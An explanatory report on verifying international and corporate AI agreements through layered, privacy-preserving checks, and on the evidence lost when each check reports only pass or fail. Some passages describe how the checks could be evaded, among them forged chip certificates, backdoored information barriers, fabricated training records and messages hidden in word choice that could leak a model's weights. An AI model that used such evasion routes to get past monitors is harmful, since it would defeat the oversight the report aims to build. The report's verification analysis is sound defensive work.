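# Information lost when privacy-preserving AI verification layers report only pass or fail

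## Verification layers, confidentiality and the two kinds of error

An agreement on AI is a promise between states, or between companies, about how they will build or use AI systems. The parties might promise not to deploy a very capable model widely before testing whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Verification means checking whether they keep the promise. Researchers borrow two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the party whose computing is under scrutiny, and the *verifier* is the party that wants evidence of compliance. In a treaty between rivals, each side is usually both prover and verifier.

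The case for verifying AI agreements starts from mistrust, because a state that holds back its own development while a rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if it had never signed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that states may therefore refuse limits they would otherwise accept. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but don't because neither can rely on the other. They cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which they say became possible partly because the two sides had found new ways to check missiles.

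Companies face a commercial version of the same problem, since a firm that spends time on safety can fall behind one that does not. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that developers may need to slow the most advanced work, and proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories. This is a proposal, not current US regulation, as The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* points out. Chip sellers also have a reason to want verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could lift some export bans on whole countries if they could verify how buyers use the chips.

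Provers will not let a verifier check a data centre by reading everything in it. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would in effect have copied the model. The code contains methods that competitors would like to have, the data include customers' traffic, and some of the computing may serve armies or intelligence agencies. Some facts are less sensitive than others. Baker and colleagues think that provers could disclose which chips they own much more readily than what they do with them, and recall that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But checking an agreement about how models are trained and used requires the more sensitive kind of fact. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between verification and secrecy the transparency-security tradeoff, and regard it as the central political difficulty for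 some of the agreements they study.

One way around the difficulty is to run the tests where the verifier cannot see the secrets and to release very little information. At minimum, a test discloses only whether the prover passed. This *pass/fail report* is a single bit, whereas the weights of a large model may fill terabytes. A single bit is appealing because even kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or some training data, as Baker and colleagues warn.

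### The six layers

A *layer* is one check, or a group of similar checks, that yields its own evidence about compliance. Baker and colleagues use the word more strictly. They split verification into four claims that the verifier must establish:

1. The prover really did the training and deployment that it declared.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. Known data centres do no other large-scale work.
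4. There are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

They define a complete layer as one that has a mechanism for checking each claim and could verify an agreement by itself. They describe six such layers, all for verifying activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could then sign a certificate for each piece of work, for example to confirm that a given model came from given code and data. This layer offers the most direct view of the computation. But it depends on the prover's own chips, which may come from suppliers that the verifier does not trust, and individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies several times.

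Two further layers put the monitoring equipment outside the chips. In the second layer, network taps record a sample of the data that pass between chips or servers, and the verifier's software looks for traffic that the declared work would not have produced. In the third, analog sensors record physical quantities such as power draw. Trusted computers re-run random segments of the declared work to check that the results match, and the verifier then checks whether that work accounts for all the power the chips drew. Both kinds of device could be added to existing hardware. But the verifier must infer what a chip is doing from outside measurements, and a smaller violation could go undetected within their margin of error.

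The last three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Large groups find it hard to keep a secret, and Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. States could set up these layers quickly, since all three have long histories in other fields, but it is unclear how well they would work. A violator could confine the work to a few well-vetted people under surveillance, and the automation of AI engineering may reduce the number of people who need to know about it.

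The main reason to combine several of these layers is that they have different weaknesses. A prover who forges a chip's certificates must also make the power readings consistent with them and keep the engineers who designed the forgery quiet. The personnel layers therefore provide a backup and also make the technical layers harder to defeat. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that every verification tool is imperfect and that verifiers will often have to combine them.

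Stacking layers has a limit, because a rational violator will target whichever of the four claims the verifier checks worst. The regime as a whole is therefore about as good as its check on that claim. Five excellent checks on a declared data centre do nothing about an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", meaning that the layers rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways. Statistical independence is a stronger property, and nobody has shown that real layers have it.

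### How far such schemes have got

AI verification technology is not very advanced as of December 2026. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for technical readiness and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. For example, meters inside the chip that count its operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. The European Union attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but according to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom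 all lack an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report.

Researchers have begun to build parts of these verification layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the network-tap layer, at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export-control enforcement to try out mechanisms that later agreements could adopt. In November 2026, a prototype analog sensor produced measured error rates, which this report uses below.

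No agreement in force appears to have its parties verify each other's AI computing with a stack of layers like the one above. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each would have to share. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions no means of checking that either side does so.

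### Scores, thresholds and errors

The November prototype shows what a layer's evidence looks like before anyone reduces it to pass or fail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. His software split the recording into five-second windows and described each with 25 features. A statistical model trained only on declared, permitted work then computed how much each window differed from that work. The result is a *score*, a number that a layer computes from its evidence, with higher values more suspicious. A layer turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a *threshold*. Kimpson set the threshold at the value that the top 5% of windows exceeded in a separate recording of declared work, and the system flagged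 anything above it.

Such a system can make two kinds of error. It can flag a compliant prover, and the probability of this is the *false-alarm rate*. It can also fail to flag a violating prover, and the probability of this is the miss rate. The *detection rate* is 100% minus the miss rate. Counting by windows, Kimpson found false-alarm rates of 0.6% while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle, and the system flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. These are very good figures, but they come from one chip running a small model, and the operator in the tests did not adjust his behaviour to the detector. The tests show that a sensor can yield a usable score, but not how well it would work against a determined state.

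Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through, and lowering it does the reverse. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does, and in this setting false alarms do a lot. Baker and colleagues say a verifier could respond to a suspicious finding by asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding tests that output more information or, in an extreme case, asking the prover to switch off computing clusters. A false alarm would therefore lead a compliant prover to reveal some of the secrets that the pass/fail report was meant to protect. More frequent verdicts also produce more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a compliant prover can expect a false accusation about once every eight years if verdicts are monthly, and about once in just under two years if they are weekly.

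A threshold treats a score just above the line exactly like one far above it. The *likelihood ratio* keeps the difference. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is under violation than under compliance:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{violation})}{p(x \mid \text{compliance})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless, a ratio of 50 counts strongly against the prover, and a ratio of 1/50 counts just as strongly in the prover's favour. The probability of a violation depends on both this ratio and how suspicious the verifier was beforehand. If the verifier initially thought that one prover in a hundred cheats, evidence with a ratio of 50 should raise the estimated probability of a violation to about one in three.

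With several layers, the verifier has to turn several results into one verdict, and there are broadly three ways to do it.

- **Hard fusion** combines the layers' pass/fail reports, for example by counting the failures.
- **Soft fusion** combines each layer's likelihood ratio or graded score, so that several mildly suspicious results can add up to a strong one.
- **Raw-data fusion** analyses the layers' measurements jointly, so that the analyst can read a power trace, say, in the light of the network traffic from the same minute.

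Kimpson's monitor already does something like hard fusion within a single layer, since it raises an alarm when the system has flagged three of five consecutive windows. Hard fusion requires the prover to supply one bit from each layer, soft fusion requires a number, and raw-data fusion requires the recordings themselves, or at least a trusted place to analyse them.

### A running example

We can compare the methods by calculating their results in a simple case. Suppose a prover faces five layers, each of which computes a score that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 if the prover complies with the agreement and 2 if it violates it. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the *separation*, written *d*, so here *d* = 2. The layers are statistically independent given whether the prover complies, so if we already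 know that, knowing the score at one layer doesn't help us predict the score at another.

A separation of 2 makes a mediocre check. With the threshold halfway between the means, at 1, a single layer catches 84% of violations but also flags 16% of compliant provers. Raising the threshold to 2.33 lowers the false-alarm rate to 1%, which states might tolerate, but the layer then catches only 37% of violations. The likelihood ratio for a score *x* is *e*<sup>2*x* − 2</sup>, or about 7 for a score of 2 and about 55 for a score of 3.

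Finally, the combined false-alarm rate is fixed at 1%, meaning the verifier may flag at most 1% of compliant provers, whatever rule it uses to merge the five results. The limit has to apply to the whole stack. If each layer had its own 1% false-alarm rate and a single failure were enough for an accusation, the stack would flag 4.9% of compliant provers. Holding the combined rate constant also keeps the comparison fair, because any method can catch more violators by flagging more provers.

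The numbers in this example are illustrative and were not measured on real layers. On the same bell-curve assumptions, Kimpson's windows would correspond to a separation of more than 5, where reducing the score to pass or fail loses little information. There is no figure to use for whistleblower programmes and interviews. Independence is perhaps the most doubtful assumption, since a prover who is good at disguising work from a power sensor may well be good at disguising it from a network tap. Still, the example covers the situation where stacking matters most, in which no single layer is good enough and the verdict has to combine several middling ones. If each of the five layers keeps its score secret and reports only pass or fail, with false alarms still at 1%, how many more violations go unseen?

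## How a layer's evidence is reduced to one bit

A layer that reports only pass or fail still has to measure and calculate as much as any other. Its designers must decide where the secret evidence goes, what a machine computes from it, what the machine outputs, and how each side can be sure it does nothing else. Nuclear inspectors faced these questions decades before anyone asked them about AI, and their answer is the easiest to understand.

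### The information barrier in warhead inspection

A state that dismantles nuclear warheads may want to show an inspector that they are real, but the radiation from a warhead reveals how it is built. MacArthur points out in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object is itself classified. The solution he describes is an *information barrier*, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that surrounds the detectors and lets only unclassified information out.

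MacArthur et al. (2001) specified such a system for plutonium. A computer inside the barrier uses neutron counts and a gamma-ray spectrum to work out whether plutonium is present, the ratio of its isotopes, its mass and whether it is in metallic form. It compares each result with an unclassified threshold. The inspector sees only a row of lights, green if the object is consistent with the declaration and red if it is not. If the mass threshold were 500 grams, a green light for mass would show that the object contained at least that much plutonium, but not how much more. Each light is one bit, so four lights can disclose up to four bits.

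Both sides can study the equipment, because its design is unclassified even though the data inside are classified. Inspectors can use it in open mode, where they measure unclassified plutonium and see the full data on a screen, or in closed mode, where they measure the classified object and see only the lights. If the detectors and computer can be shown to work the same way in both modes, correct results in open mode are a reason to trust the lights in closed mode.

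This isn't proof, however. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, consider it extremely difficult to establish that an electronic barrier has no hidden functions. The inspector could install a backdoor that leaks the measurements, or the host could install one that turns the lights green for a fake. A well-designed fake might also pass every test on the list without being a warhead, which is partly why their method compares each warhead with a known genuine one.

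Vavrek and colleagues list three requirements for an ideal check: it clears every real warhead (no false alarms), raises an alarm on every fake (no misses), and reveals nothing except whether the object is real or fake. The barrier helps only with the third requirement. The error rates depend on the detectors, the thresholds and the choice of what to measure.

### Sensors that send only an alarm

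A sensor can also reduce its evidence to one bit, with much simpler electronics. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. A prover's servers might send out the results of secret work as radio waves or sound, so the verifier installs sensors that pick up these signals, compare them with a limit, and send only an alarm. Both parties inspect a random sample of the sensors to confirm that they behave as specified.

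These sensors monitor the space around the servers, not the work the servers do. But a power monitor like Kimpson's could work the same way if its current readings stayed in a sealed box and only the alarm were wired to the outside.

If a sensor sends nothing when all is well, the verifier cannot tell whether the prover is complying or the cable has been cut. A regular all-clear signal would fix this, provided its timing carried no hidden message. Unless the sensor keeps its recordings, nobody can work out afterwards whether an alarm came from a violation or a faulty power supply.

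### Enclosures that repeat sampled work

Establishing whether a company trained a model as it said it did requires repeating part of the computation with the company's secret data. A threshold on a physical signal can't establish this. An *enclosure* is a sealed computing environment that repeats that part of the computation and releases only an agreed output.

Many commercial processors contain a small enclosure called a trusted execution environment. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how these work. The chip encrypts or isolates part of its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. When a program starts in the enclosure, the chip computes the program's *hash*, a short string of characters. Any change to the program changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the program from it. In a procedure called *attestation*,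 the chip signs a report containing the hash, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in and vouches for. A distant party can then check the signature and confirm that the chip loaded the agreed program.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, an auditing system built around such an enclosure. The prover is a cloud company that adapts its secret model to the data of a customer, who is the verifier. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The company stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes. Each hash is a *commitment*, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. The enclosure loads a chosen block, confirms that the stored numbers match their hashes, repeats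 the calculation, and reports to the customer whether the result matches the stored numbers.

The company must commit before it knows which blocks the customer will pick. If it tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checked ten at random, the customer would have about a 65% chance of catching it. In tests on a model with 14 billion parameters, the record-keeping increased training time by 11% to 28%, depending on block size.

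Anyone can check the chip's signature, but the chip itself is harder to check. Jin and colleagues assume that nobody breaks into the enclosure. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle to using these chips in AI governance is that the hardware is difficult to audit. A rival state may not accept the manufacturer's word, even if a cloud customer might.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for a trusted machine. The prover performs the calculation and produces mathematical evidence that an agreed condition holds, which the verifier can check without seeing the secrets. Cankaya puts the general form of the claim as follows: the prover knows a secret *w* such that

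$$C(x, w) = y$$

where *C* is a public program, *x* its public input and *y* its public output. In an AI agreement, *w* might be a model's weights. *C* could check that *w* matches a hash that the prover committed to earlier, and that a model with those weights turns the input *x* into the output *y*.

A simple game shows how someone can prove something about a secret without revealing any of it. Suppose a man wants to convince a colour-blind woman that two balls, which look identical to her, have different colours. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. He tells her whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. So after 20 correct answers she believes him, but she still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

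A transcript of this game would be a list of coin tosses with a matching answer beside each. She could have produced the same list herself by tossing a coin and writing each result down twice, so she cannot have learned anything about the colours from it. She was convinced only because she knew he answered without seeing the coin.

Cryptographers turn this observation into the definition. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every strategy *V*\* that the verifier might follow, there is an efficient program *S*, the *simulator*, that can fake the exchange without the secret. Whenever the claim is true,

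$$S(x, y) \approx \text{View}_{V^*}(x, y)$$

The right-hand side is everything the verifier sees during the real exchange. The sign ≈ means that no feasible test can distinguish the two sides. Since the verifier could have run the simulator alone, the exchange reveals only that the claim is true.

This guarantee doesn't cover the claim itself, so the verifier learns whatever *C*, *x* and *y* disclose. According to Cankaya, the standard systems for AI models hide the weights but build the model's architecture into *C*, so the architecture has to be public. A verifier using them would get a pass or fail along with the architecture, which a company might also want to keep secret.

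The other problem is how long proofs take to compute. Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one high-end GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters. Training a leading model involves millions of much larger steps. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the prover could commit to the whole run and prove only the steps an auditor picks. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

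Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design also needs evidence from outside the prover's control, because a trainer could make up a consistent record of a training run that never happened, commit to it, and produce valid proofs about it. To tie the record to a real run, they would have the auditor's devices hash the traffic between the servers.

### One challenge from start to finish

Cankaya's system combines commitments, alarm-only sensors and an enclosure. He would replace the enclosure with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. He avoids any digital chip that both sides would have to trust. He notes that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to make such chips and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

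Suppose that a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre.

1. The question and the reply cross a network tap, which does not know where the question begins or ends. It sees a stream of bytes mixed with everyone else's, and computes a hash for each group of packets.
2. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. A splitter in the glass fibre gives the prover an identical copy, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest that lists what each stretch of it contained.
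3. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an auditing environment inside the prover's data centre.
4. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation. These go to at least three separate sets of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes and repeats the model's computation. It then screens the work against the rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list and that the reply did not serve a banned purpose.
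6. The sets compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. The agreed result passes through equipment that strips out hidden signals, and both parties receive it.

If every check passes, the output may be only the hashes the verifier asked about. The verifier already has those hashes, so the only new information is that they passed.

Cankaya suggests that when something is wrong, the result could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. If the verifier challenged 1,000 records, a report that either clears them all or identifies one suspicious record has 1,001 possible values and can carry about ten bits. A report that could identify any combination of them could carry up to 1,000 bits. Such reports are no longer pass/fail, but pointing to a record lets an investigation start there instead of requiring access to everything.

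The verifier can also learn from how a challenge fails. The prover may be unable to produce data that match a hash, the repeated computation may give a different answer, or the computers may disagree with one another. With a pass and a clear breach of the rules, that makes five outcomes, or a little over two bits if the verifier can tell them all apart. A dishonest machine could disagree on purpose as a signal, so Cankaya wants the parties to set a limit on such faults in advance. The prover may also choose to publish a rough version of the manifest, stating, for example, that certain hashes belong to a file download.

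Random challenges make the scheme affordable. If a fraction *p* of the records break the rules and every check recognises a bad record, the chance that *n* checks find at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsifies 1% of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a 96% chance for 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. But these figures assume that a check never misses a false record and never flags an accurate one, and whether this is realistic depends on what the check tests.

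### Exact conditions and noisy scores

Some checks test whether an exact condition holds, such as whether stored traffic matches its hash. The match fails if the prover has altered even one character, and otherwise succeeds unless equipment has malfunctioned. An exact condition cannot be partly met, so the evidence is a single bit and a pass/fail report discards none of it.

Other checks compute a score, such as the plutonium mass measured inside an information barrier or the strength of a radio signal near a server, and compare it with a threshold. Both scores vary between measurements for innocent reasons, and reducing them to pass or fail does discard information.

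A verifier that repeats a computation often can't check it by comparing hashes, because the same program with the same input often gives different outputs. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

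GPUs keep more digits, but they still round, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. They split each sum among many small units that work in parallel, and the order varies with the conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traced the differences in results to factors including the chip model, the software version and the number of requests the chip processes together. Major software updates changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash, so an auditor who repeats the work under slightly different conditions needs a threshold for deciding whether the answer is close enough.

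AFTUNE runs an exact check and a threshold check on every block. The enclosure first compares hashes to confirm that the stored numbers are the ones the company committed to. It then measures the relative error between the stored results and its own, and passes the block if the error is below a threshold. When Jin and colleagues tested this on models answering questions in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the errors that arose without tampering were so large that an attacker could hide real changes among them. Using 32-bit numbers made these errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

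Even a small tolerance can matter in a large data centre. If an auditor accepts replies that differ slightly from the recomputed ones, a prover can hide messages in the choice of words. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the remaining capacity for hidden messages at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

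Cankaya found that recomputation on GPUs under fixed conditions gave results identical to the last bit, except in certain routines where parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. He then wrote software that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of several types of Nvidia GPU, and he validated it on a full pass through a model with four billion parameters. He argues that if provers recorded the conditions of each computation, verifiers could check it with a simple pass or fail. The only condition that changes from moment to moment is the number of requests in the batch, so provers would need to record one extra number. The software is a proof of concept, and he did not design it for speed.

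Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar problem. They rely on exact arithmetic with whole numbers, so existing systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's own arithmetic, which requires training runs that anyone can repeat bit for bit. They report that making training repeatable on eight GPUs added 1.6% to 8.2% overhead. But one common way of splitting a model across chips is much harder to make repeatable, and the available settings for it reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

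Exact recomputation would establish that the work took place as the prover declared, but not that it was allowed. Checking a model against an approved list is exact, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone run a disinformation campaign takes judgement. Cankaya expects AI systems to do much of this screening inside the enclosure. He cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads the private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Such a judge will sometimes approve forbidden work and reject allowed work.

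Suppose each random check has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the errors are independent. Then 300 checks of a fully compliant prover have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. This is the same as the chance that 300 perfect checks would catch a prover who falsifies 1% of the records. If a single failure is enough for an accusation, each check can flag only about one innocent record in 30,000 to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole batch at 1%.

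A zero-knowledge proof can show beyond reasonable doubt that a score fell below the agreed threshold, but cryptography does not make the score less noisy as evidence of what the prover did. All five layers in the running example rely on noisy scores, so a single layer would miss 63% of violations even with a flawless proof that its score was below 2.33.

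## What a threshold discards at a single layer

Once a layer has computed a score, no further processing can make that score better evidence. The processing has no access to the truth about the prover, so it can preserve the information in the score or lose some of it, but it cannot add any. Information theorists call this the *data-processing inequality*. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2023), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, write it as

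$$I_f(\mathbf{T}p, \mathbf{T}q) \le I_f(p, q)$$

*p* and *q* are the distributions of the score under violation and compliance, **T** is any rule that turns scores into reports, and *I<sub>f</sub>* is one of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Measured by *I<sub>f</sub>*, the distributions of violators' and compliant provers' reports differ no more than the distributions of their scores.

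The two sides are equal if the verifier can still work out the likelihood ratio from the report. Statisticians call a summary with this property a *sufficient statistic*. It can be much smaller than the data. If a layer in the running example takes ten independent readings, the verifier needs only their mean, because the likelihood ratio for all ten depends on nothing else. Comparing a number with a threshold usually loses information, because the verifier can't work out the likelihood ratio from pass or fail alone.

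When a layer checks an exact condition, such as whether stored traffic matches its hash, a pass/fail report contains all the information about whether the condition holds, and a sound zero-knowledge proof of that condition loses practically nothing. The statistical loss therefore occurs at the noisy layers, where the verifier never learns how far a score was from the threshold.

Some information is usually lost before the layer applies its threshold. For example, the score from Kimpson's power monitor measures how unusual a window is, which is not quite the likelihood ratio, since an unusual window may be no more probable under violation than under compliance. The calculations below start from the score and ignore any information lost in computing it.

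### Four scores, two reports

With its threshold set at 1.25, one layer of the running example fails 10.6% of compliant provers and 77.3% of violators. At this threshold, a majority vote of five such layers would flag 1% of compliant provers. The single layer's likelihood ratio is 7.3 for a "fail" (77.3% / 10.6%) and 0.25 for a "pass" (22.7% / 89.4%).

The table compares these values with the likelihood ratios of four possible scores. The "probability" columns are for a verifier who initially thought that one prover in a hundred cheats.

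| Score | Ratio for the score | Probability of violation | Report | Ratio for the report | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.02% | pass | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5% | pass | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8% | fail | 7.3 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 403 | 80% | fail | 7.3 | 6.9% |

A score of 4 would convince most people that something was wrong, because only about one compliant reading in 32,000 is that high, compared with one in 44 under violation. A score of 1.3 is barely evidence. The verifier receives "fail" in both cases and has to treat them alike. The value of 7.3 is the average ratio across all failing scores, weighted by how often compliant provers produce them, so it overstates the evidence from weak scores and greatly understates the evidence from strong ones.

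Scores between 1 and 1.25 are slightly more probable under violation, but the layer passes them, so the verifier becomes less suspicious when it should become slightly more suspicious. This happens in about 7% of violations.

Discarding the score matters only when the verifier combines the pass/fail report with other evidence, such as more readings from the same layer, reports from other layers or a tip from an intelligence service. The verifier then needs to know how strong each piece of evidence is. With one score and no other evidence, a verifier who may flag 1% of compliant provers can do no better than flag scores above 2.33, as the pass/fail report already does. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more violators.

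### How fast errors shrink with more readings

The cost of thresholds is easiest to measure when a layer takes many readings and reports on each separately. Suppose the readings are independent and the verifier uses them as well as possible. The probability of a wrong verdict then falls roughly as *e*<sup>−*nE*</sup>, where *n* is the number of readings and *E* is the *error exponent*. If *E* doubles, the verifier needs half as many readings for the same accuracy. Zhu and Chen (2016), in *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus*, give the standard formula for the best possible exponent, the *Chernoff information*:

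$$E = -\min_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \ln \int p(x)^{\lambda}\, q(x)^{1-\lambda}\, dx$$

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 if they are identical, which makes *E* zero, and it shrinks as they separate. With *n* independent readings the overlaps multiply, so errors fall exponentially.

For two normal distributions with separation *d*, the integral is *e*<sup>−λ(1−λ)*d*²/2</sup>. This is smallest at λ = ½, so full scores have the exponent

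$$E_{\text{score}} = \frac{d^2}{8}$$

Now put a threshold halfway between the means. Each report is wrong with the same probability ε, whether the prover complies or not, and the integral becomes a sum over two outcomes. The result is

$$E_{\text{bit}} = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln\left[4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\right]$$

At *d* = 2, ε is 15.9%, so the exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.314. The bit keeps 62.7% of it.

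When the signal is weak, ε is close to one half and 1 − 2ε is about *d*/√(2π). Then 4ε(1 − ε) is about 1 − *d*²/2π, and the exponent is about *d*²/4π. Dividing by *d*²/8 gives 2/π, or about 0.637, so a midpoint threshold keeps nearly two thirds of the exponent even when the signal is very faint.

| Separation *d* | Error rate of one report | Fraction of the exponent kept | Readings needed, compared with full scores |
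|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 50% | 0.637 | 1.57 times |
| 1 | 31% | 0.634 | 1.58 times |
| 2 | 16% | 0.627 | 1.59 times |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.605 | 1.65 times |
| very large | close to 0 | 0.5 | 2 times |

The fraction tends to one half because noise can make a vote give the wrong result more easily than an average. Noise has to move the mean of all the scores by half the separation to make the average wrong, but it only has to push half the scores just across the threshold to make the vote wrong.

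Strong layers therefore lose a larger share of their exponent than weak ones, but the loss matters less because a verifier rarely needs to combine many of their reports. At a separation of 5, about what Kimpson's windows imply, the midpoint threshold keeps 0.59 of the exponent, but each report is wrong 0.6% of the time.

The exponents describe long series of readings, but the comparison is similar for short ones. When *d* = 2, a verifier needs six full scores to keep both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate below 1%, or nine pass/fail reports with the threshold at the midpoint. The ratio of 1.5 is close to the theoretical 1.59.

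### When the false-alarm rate is fixed

The Chernoff information treats false alarms and misses alike, and both shrink as readings accumulate. An agreement might instead fix the false-alarm rate, say at 1%, and use every additional reading to reduce misses. In that case, by Stein's lemma, which Zhu and Chen also set out, the best exponent for the miss rate is the *relative entropy* of the two distributions, which is the average logarithm of *q*/*p* when the prover complies. This exponent is the same for any fixed false-alarm rate.

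For full scores, the relative entropy is *d*²/2, or 2 in the running example. For a pass/fail report with false-alarm rate *a* and detection rate *b*, it is

$$a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The fraction that survives now depends much more on the threshold. These are the figures for *d* = 2:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate of one report | Detection rate of one report | Fraction kept, both errors shrinking | Fraction kept, false alarms fixed |
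|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34% | 95% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 1.25 | 11% | 77% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The best threshold for a long series is now about 0.4, at which a single report flags a third of compliant provers. That rate is acceptable because no one would accuse a prover on a single report. A violator escapes only by producing about as many passes as a compliant prover would, and a low threshold makes passes rare for violators. With the best threshold, the fraction also rises with separation instead of falling, from 0.64 at *d* = 2 to 0.65 at *d* = 4, and it approaches 1 for very strong signals.

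An engineer who builds one layer on its own would naturally set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, as in the last row. This is the right choice if the layer decides alone, but it loses almost four fifths of the exponent if the verifier pools many reports. In the short-series example, the verifier would need 15 reports instead of nine to bring both error rates below 1%. The parties should therefore decide how to combine the reports before they fix the thresholds.

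### How bad the loss can get

Real scores may not follow a bell curve. Pensia and colleagues ask how much a single bit can cost for any pair of distributions. They count the *sample complexity*, the smallest number of readings *n*\* for which the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at most 10%. If each reading yields one well-chosen bit, the number required is at most

$$c \, n^* \log n^*$$

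where *c* is a constant. They also prove that this bound is tight, because for some distributions the logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

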